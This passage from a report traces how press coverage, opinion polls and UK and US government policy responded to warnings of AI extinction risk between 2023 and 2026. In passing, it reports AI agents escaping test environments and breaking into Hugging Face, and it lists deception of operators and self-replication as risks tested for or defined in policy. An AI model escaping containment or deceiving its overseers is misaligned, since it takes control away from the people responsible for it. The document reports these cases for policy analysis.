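The tone did darken, though. Two annotators read 400 sentences that contained danger-related frames, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Fraud, cheating and other concrete abuses account for much of the increase. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% by one annotator's count and 30.5% by the other's. This group would include talk of extinction, but also passing remarks about "the dangers of AI". The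 sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the Bing story, Yudkowsky's essay and Hinton's resignation, but hardly any coverage of the extinction statement.

A longer study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), counted news reports of existential risk directly. The researchers searched for English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and managed to download 42,853 articles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported a negative effect of AI, and to summarise each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The existential risk category included human extinction, loss of control leading to war, and AI that works against human interests.

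Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles (6.7% in North America and 9.0% in Europe). About half of the articles dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third with legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Environmental harm appeared least often, in 1.9%.

These percentages cover only articles that reported something bad about AI. The articles on existential risk make up less than 3% of all 42,853 that the researchers downloaded. GPT-4o's labels often differed from the human ones, so the researchers kept only the categories in which it had identified at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves. Even if it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly added none, their true share of the articles reporting something bad would be only about 10%.

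Talk of extinction clearly did not dominate the news in this sample, but a critic could still reasonably say, without contradicting these figures, that it got unusually prominent coverage for a short time. The sample covers 34 months, eleven of them before ChatGPT, and an average over that period can hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when the topic was hard to avoid. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page twenty. And the researchers could not download articles behind paywalls, which include much of what officials and other journalists read.

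The result also depends on how researchers draw their categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different scheme, taken from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. One of its categories combines AI systems that could cause mass harm with ordinary failures, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily. In the United States, 20% of the articles reported something in this category. Left-leaning American outlets tended to cover the unreliable products, while right-leaning ones tended to cover possible human extinction. The 20% figure would therefore be misleading as evidence that the press was obsessed with doom.

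Misuse got more coverage, though little of it seems to have concerned catastrophes. It appeared in 43% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets, where the examples include a government plot to "make AI woke". Left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right content, and the researchers found very few articles in those outlets about chatbots advising terrorists on biological weapons. The researchers didn't count such stories in the 7% figure for existential risk, because they classed instructions for biological weapons as content safety. The press therefore gave less attention to catastrophic misuse than to disputes over political bias.

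### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even modest coverage could do damage if it crowded out better-founded worries. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. It said such talk suits the technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm their products already do. Bender and Burrell had criticised the extinction statement on similar grounds.

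Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them. If fear of extinction displaces other fears, those who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about the immediate harms.

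Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made study participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about AI's immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction.

Reading a few headlines once is a poor imitation of months of news, and answers given minutes later may not last. A more serious limitation is that survey participants can say they are very concerned about ten different risks, while ministers have limited time and legislatures can pass only so many laws. People who complain of distraction are often thinking of these limits on government. The experiments make it hard to argue that doom-laden headlines leave voters indifferent to discrimination, but a government might still neglect one risk because it is dealing with another.

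Critics have a stronger case when they object to the people the press quotes. Reporters quote Altman on extinction, for example, though his company sells AI products. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI more often reported someone's statement and more often mentioned people in positions of power, such as company heads. Earlier research they cite found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in Britain and America.

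Editors can reply that Hinton's resignation was news by any ordinary standard. To leave it out because his prediction was speculative, they would have had to decide a question that scientists still disputed. The press also covered present harms. Journalists helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. In the content analyses, such subjects got far more space than extinction.

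### Journalism paid for by AI safety donors

The argument about coverage sharpened when donors who feared catastrophic AI risk began funding some of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters, places them in newsrooms and pays them a stipend. *Time* was one of the first outlets to take a fellow. The center's funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Meanwhile, other journalists investigated what the same circle of donors was funding in Washington.

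Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology coverage and a persistent critic of AI alarm, counts Tarbell's fellowship programme among the ways wealthy people who believe AI could cause human extinction have promoted that view. Tarbell responds that funders have no say over what the fellows write, and that editors at the host outlets decide what to publish. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which has criticised the AI safety field for its insularity.

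Both sides could be right, because a donor can affect coverage without interfering with any article. The choice of which young reporters get a start in the field, and of what their training emphasises, can matter for years. Other foundations that pay for journalism have the same kind of influence, and readers can allow for it only if outlets disclose the money. However, the programme cannot explain the surge of 2023, because it was then in its first year and had a handful of fellows, while the monthly number of articles on the big news sites had already risen sixfold.

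### Worry about extinction from 2023 to 2026

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

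Concern probably did not rise steadily in between. In a survey of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% said they were very or somewhat concerned when asked much the same question. That was a smaller share than among either liberals or conservatives in 2023. This may be partly because no warning in late 2024 was as prominent as those of spring 2023.

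Only liberals became more worried, although conservatives lived through the same advances in AI and much the same warnings. Party politics probably explains this difference better than the advances and warnings alone. Trump opposed slowing AI down and dismissed the fears, and some of his opponents may have become readier to believe whatever he dismissed. Press coverage does not seem to have started the split. Up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample reported existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on AI's negative effects against 6.8%. The parties also differ on AI's risks more broadly. In a survey of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

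YouGov's extinction question is more useful for comparing one year with another than for judging how many people really expect extinction. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who considered YouGov a reputable pollster still thought the question's wording probably biased the answers. A person can also be concerned about a possibility while thinking it remote. Questions about likelihood have problems too. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Some people evidently choose "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

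In the same survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This counts against the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. It does not show that using AI causes the worry, because frequent users may differ from other people in age or education.

In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults on whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. According to Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% said yes and 17% said no. The wording favored a yes, since almost anything could be used dangerously, and the result doesn't distinguish respondents who feared only blackmail from those who feared a plague.

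### The polls of September 2026

Politico's poll began on 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon's resignation and one day after Amodei's essay. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online over three days, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant", 26% called it moderate, and 22% thought it very small or saw none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That headline goes further than the poll does, because only 37% chose one of the two strongest answers and a person who calls the risk moderate is not necessarily terrified.

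Other polls that year produced quite different numbers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". On a milder fear, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

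The polls could have produced figures of 27%, 63% and 73% even if public opinion had not changed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could honestly tell the first pollster that extinction is unlikely, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. The word "potentially" in Quinnipiac's question makes it even easier to agree. Some of the difference may come from a real rise in worry over the summer, or from comparing registered voters with all adults, but these polls can't separate those causes from the wording.

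The number of options affects the answers about policy in the same way. When Politico offered two options, 48% of respondents agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% chose a slowdown, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also summarized its respondents as wanting to slow development but not stop it. A politician who read only the Politico poll could overestimate support for a complete halt.

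Quinnipiac also asked people whether misuse or loss of control concerned them more. Although the news that month included many stories about rogue agents, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. The older communities had raised both fears from the start, but much of the public seems to have found misuse, the simpler one, more convincing.

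Most people distrusted the heads of AI companies, but many thought their warnings were sincere. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them. In Politico's poll, about half thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% put the warnings down to marketing. These answers are compatible, because people have more reason to distrust an executive who keeps building a product he believes might kill everyone.

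To tell whether a week of alarming headlines changed people's minds, pollsters need to have asked the same question beforehand, and ideally to ask it again once the story has faded. Quinnipiac had asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. On this question, the large rise came well before Coxon and Amodei spoke, and their warnings made no visible difference. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which draws on a survey from late June, also describes concern growing over several years. Neither survey rules out an effect on fear of extinction, because people's views of AI at work or school may not depend on what they think about human survival.

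How much people worry is also a poor guide to how they vote. In Jain's poll only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. "Don't care" is a harsh description of people who may have put their rent first, but a politician could ignore them with little political risk. By the autumn the demand for action looked stronger. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most wanted it to grow the economy, but the pollsters did not ask them to choose among these goals.

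## How the British government changed its position

The British government changed its view of the danger from AI within months in 2023, without waiting for voters to demand action. In March ministers treated human extinction as a remote possibility for officials to monitor. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and founded a public body to study them. His government still thought new laws could wait, and as of December 2026 Britain has no law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

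### From a white paper to a summit

On 29 March 2023, the day *Time* published Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. It ruled out a new AI regulator and, for the time being, new legislation. Donelan thought legislation would risk "undue burdens on businesses". Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including fairness and accountability, each in its own field. Donelan's foreword mentions everyday uses of AI, such as satnavs and streaming services. The paper mentions existential risk only briefly, in a box about risks that no single regulator covers, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for officials to monitor.

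People who had worked on the subject for years were glad of even this mention. A Cambridge researcher quoted by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) found it encouraging and looked forward to advising the government.

The government's first funding for the new models was mainly industrial policy. In late April Sunak and Donelan announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. Its job, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was "accelerating the UK's capability". The announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), singled out safety and reliability, but as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would adopt AI. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding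 for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pieters (2023) judged the main motive to be economic growth.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In two months the idea of existential risk from AI had moved from a box in a policy paper to a statement in the prime minister's name. Discussing the threat did not commit anyone to believing in it, however, and the statement also defends the white paper's "agile" approach. After the one-sentence warning about extinction was published on 30 May, Sunak said he was "looking very carefully" at such risks.

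In June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn, and he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had put money into more than 50 AI start-ups, and in April he had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Tech Monitor (2023) reported that he agreed to sell his stakes in any company building foundation models or safety tools for them. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still described the job as leadership in both "AI safety and development". Hogarth wrote more bluntly that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety" and asked safety researchers to get in touch, in a message that a forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, passed on to effective altruists.

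Ministers renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a statement published by UK Parliament. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society, and his officials published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, summarised both in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023). According to Gill, Sunak spoke of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also raised the possibility that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, but advised against alarm for now. The discussion paper, however, described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the benefits of AI.

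In the speech Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, which replaced the taskforce at the time of the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, again had a foreword by Donelan. She wrote about a "Sputnik moment for humanity" rather than satnavs, and quoted I. J. Good, the mathematician who had predicted an intelligence explosion: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

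### Why Sunak's government changed its mind

The order of events fits the simplest explanation, that ministers listened to the experts. Between the white paper and the meeting of 24 May, the press covered the pause letter, Hogarth published his essay and Hinton left Google. The extinction statement came too late to affect the wording of 24 May, but it could have affected the decisions in June, and Hogarth cited it when he recruited researchers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, wrote in its response to the white paper that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March" and pointed to growing concern about "societal-scale risks" (CLTR, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, 2023).

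Sunak also heard about the danger directly from the companies. Besides the May meeting, Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Andrea Miotti of the AI safety firm Conjecture called the closeness between companies and part of the safety movement "a real regulatory capture story", meaning that firms had won over the people who should restrain them. The companies did get an arrangement that suited them, with voluntary cooperation and no law, but they did not have to talk the government out of legislating, because it had already decided against that in March.

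Hassabis's later visit to Downing Street suggests that access to ministers does not by itself determine what they do. Sunak had consulted him about an existential threat. In November 2024 he was the guest at the cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's Labour ministers, who were facing budget cuts and looking for a solution to their financial problems, agreed on their commitment to AI.

Laurie Clarke offered a third explanation in Politico in September 2023, reporting that people tied to effective altruism had helped push existential risk up the agenda. Three of four organisations that had just become partners of the taskforce, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had received money from the movement's donors. Matt Clifford, a government adviser on the taskforce and the summit, had told an effective altruist conference in June that people who cared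 about AI safety should consider joining government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating frontier models. The paper, co-written by staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, discussed licensing the most powerful models.

Clarke's evidence is stronger on how the movement influenced the government's response than on why ministers began to worry. Hogarth took over in June, the think tank's head of AI policy was still arranging a part-time secondment in August, and the partners joined around September, all after the May meeting. Clifford is an important exception because he had advised on the taskforce from April, but a government spokesperson denied that he belonged to the core of the movement. He had also warned the conference that playing up the apocalypse rarely worked on policymakers.

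Belfield, an effective altruist, told Clarke that existential-risk groups had petitioned the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it", he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." He had some reason to play down the movement's influence while it was under attack. But if these groups had made the same arguments for years with little effect, something else must have made ministers receptive in spring 2023. When the government then needed people and research quickly, the movement had both ready. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected that the taskforce favoured industry voices, often the same people as the effective altruists, over civil society and the communities AI affected.

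Sunak's diplomatic ambitions help to explain why his main response was a summit, arranged before the government had settled its own rules. He had perhaps less than a year left in office, and Gill suggested that leading the world on AI might have looked like his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought that Sunak should "be taken at his word", because a summit on AI would hardly win votes. These ambitions cannot by themselves explain the government's new worry about extinction, since it had already aspired to "lead the international conversation" in its March white paper, which discussed extinction only in a box.

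After the summit, Gill (2023) judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that it had succeeded on its own narrow terms, citing a permanent institute and an agreement that governments would test new models. He also warned that British influence might already have peaked, because most of the leading companies were American.

### What the institute can and cannot require

The institute tests advanced AI models, does research on safety and passes information between companies, governments and researchers. The founding paper listed four subjects for the institute's first tests: misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking; harm to society, including bias and discrimination; how easily someone could break a model's safeguards or steal the model; and loss of control, including abilities such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself. The list included problems that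 AI ethics researchers had raised as well as those of the older safety communities.

The government also wrote in the founding paper that "The Institute is not a regulator". Its staff would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. They also depended on companies for access to their models. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

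The voluntary system has given the institute real access to models. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that they were used to identify risks in advance. The peer who spoke next recalled that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen. The institute's access therefore depends on the American government's permission as well as Anthropic's goodwill.

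A company can also refuse to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give access to new models, disclose accidents, or act when its own assessment of a model differs from the public one. If the institute's testers find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus and the company disagrees, the testers can tell ministers, but neither group has a specific power to stop the release.

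The institute is well funded for its field. It started with the taskforce's researchers and £100 million, and in the founding paper the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it needed the money. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa describes its team as the world's largest working on the science of AI safety, and the institute as the only well-resourced body of its kind. The government's latest Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Only part of this is for testing models, so the totals are a poor guide to the institute's own budget.

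Members of Parliament have found the institute hard to question. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that the institute had offered to give evidence on a date when Parliament was away, and said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work".

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was handling elsewhere. A new team at the institute would work with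 the Home Office on criminal misuse.

Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, presented the change as small. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said, as quoted by Sims. His statement fits the work on weapons and hacking, but the founding paper had also promised tests for biased output and systemic discrimination.

Critics thought the government was moving closer to the United States and the armed forces. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and in June the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Rachovitsa reads this as British alignment with the Trump administration's priorities, and adds that the two governments later proposed renaming the international network of institutes, a proposal the other members rejected. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*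 (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence.

The timing makes it plausible that Britain wanted to please Washington, but does not prove it, and Britain renamed its institute before the United States renamed its own. Rachovitsa is less convincing when she writes that both institutes now deal "only" with security. She defines AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, as the British founding paper had done. Kyle used "security" to mean the safety of the country, which AI could threaten in several ways. His letter ends with the warning, taken from an international report led by Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. He added that Britain must not ignore this possibility.

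The new name therefore did more harm to AI ethics than to the older safety communities. The institute's remit no longer included bias, but it still covered biological weapons and loss of control. A minister who wanted to work on catastrophic risk could now call that work national security, a term less likely to offend an American administration hostile to talk of AI safety.

### The missing AI law

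Labour had promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models. On 31 March 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course" (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When a member asked that July whether the AI Security Institute would get legal powers, Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI "at the point of use" (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Ministers gave the same answer in May 2026, when an MP asked what they would do about existential risk beyond voluntary commitments (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

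Regulating AI at the point of use works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, since a health regulator can check how doctors use it, but it works badly for loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped during a test, before any customer was involved, so a rule that begins to apply when a hospital or bank adopts a model would have come too late.

By September 2026 the government had introduced no bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses, called for one. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommended stricter duties for riskier systems, advance approval for some, and a single regulator with the power to punish companies. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that "we are unprepared" for the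 consequences of AI, "however potentially dire they may be". The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to reply (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the full report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, deals with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and the committee's reasons had little to do with extinction. Its examples include sexual deepfakes of women and girls, and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. Yet the committee also objected that regulators cannot test a model before release or block it if the risk is unacceptable, and that the institute has no statutory power. People who fear a catastrophe want the same powers created, so a law that Parliament passed to prevent discrimination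 could also serve their aims.

The Commons business committee reached a similar conclusion in November, but it started with AI agents that had broken out of test environments. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt a release, and of any duty to report incidents. The committee acknowledged that most of the best models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling these models in Britain, but it would struggle to control how the firms train them.

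### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, began with international diplomacy, as Sunak had. At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for common standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

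On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where senior members of the Commons question the prime minister. He brought a letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models.

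In 2023 ministers had relied on outside scientists and the companies for warnings like this. This one came from the government's own staff, who had tested the models and did not sell any themselves. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four guardrails would be that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami,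 where Britain will take over the presidency for 2027.

The companies again had direct access to the prime minister. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before, and told the committee that some people in the laboratories had said "intervention is needed". His suggestion that independent experts might work inside the laboratories resembles what Amodei had proposed in September. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham had no law to cite, so he answered by describing his conversations with the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

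A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had made the subject more urgent. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He used both these attacks and the institute's letter to argue for the compact, although the attacks are evidence of misuse and the letter was mainly about loss of control. The only bill in the Prime Minister's Office announcement, on cyber security, would tighten the rules for essential services and data centres but would give the institute no power over a model before its release.

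Barker (2026) writes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham plans to host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The twelve months in Amodei's warning about swarms of agents will have passed by then.

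## How the United States government took up the risk and then turned against it

On 30 March 2023, the day after Britain published its white paper, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about Yudkowsky's prediction. Other reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery, then said that officials were working on the risks of AI. The administration's main document on those risks was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The *Blueprint* covers discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, but does not discuss extinction.

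That autumn President Biden signed an order whose definitions include models that evade human control. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and later called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. By then, however, his administration had stopped the public from using two new models, something Biden never attempted.

### From the press room to the Senate

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the White House. Biden joined briefly and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The administration announced $140 million for research institutes and a public event where hackers would test the companies' chatbots.

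Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", he said. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered by discussing jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear.

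In July the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Senators found this risk easier to deal with than a machine takeover, since governments already tried to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists. In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models.

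Meanwhile, the White House had negotiated promises that did not require legislation. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The tests would cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and whether a model could replicate itself. The companies also agreed to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The promises applied only to future models more powerful than any then on sale.

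Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, made similar promises that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that a company would face no punishment for breaking the promises.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI for senators. The topic on 6 December was "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, along with Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Janet Haven of Data & Society, who wanted Congress to concentrate on harms that people already suffered, also attended.

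The meetings led to very little legislation. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left the rules on catastrophic risk to Senate committees. The committees produced no law on frontier AI.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue.

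The strictest part of the order concerned "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could be good at tasks that seriously threaten security. The definition lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception, a problem the older safety communities had worked on for two decades.

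Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the drafters used computing power as a proxy. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

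Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, at which a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. It did not need the government's permission, and the order gave officials no new power to stop a release, even if the tests showed that the model could help someone make a virus. These requirements were much weaker than the licences Altman had proposed in May.

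Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industrial production and collect information from companies for national defence. Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Congress had not written it for peacetime oversight of software. A separate provision, based on the law behind most American sanctions, would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

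Most of the order assigned tasks to government agencies, and researchers at Stanford counted 150 requirements. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing models, the Energy Department to build tools to test for nuclear and biological dangers, and the White House science office to set rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Other agencies had to deal with discrimination, workers' rights and AI in health care. People in AI ethics and people in AI safety could therefore both find much of what they wanted in the order.

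The order was also easy to undo, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

### The US AI Safety Institute

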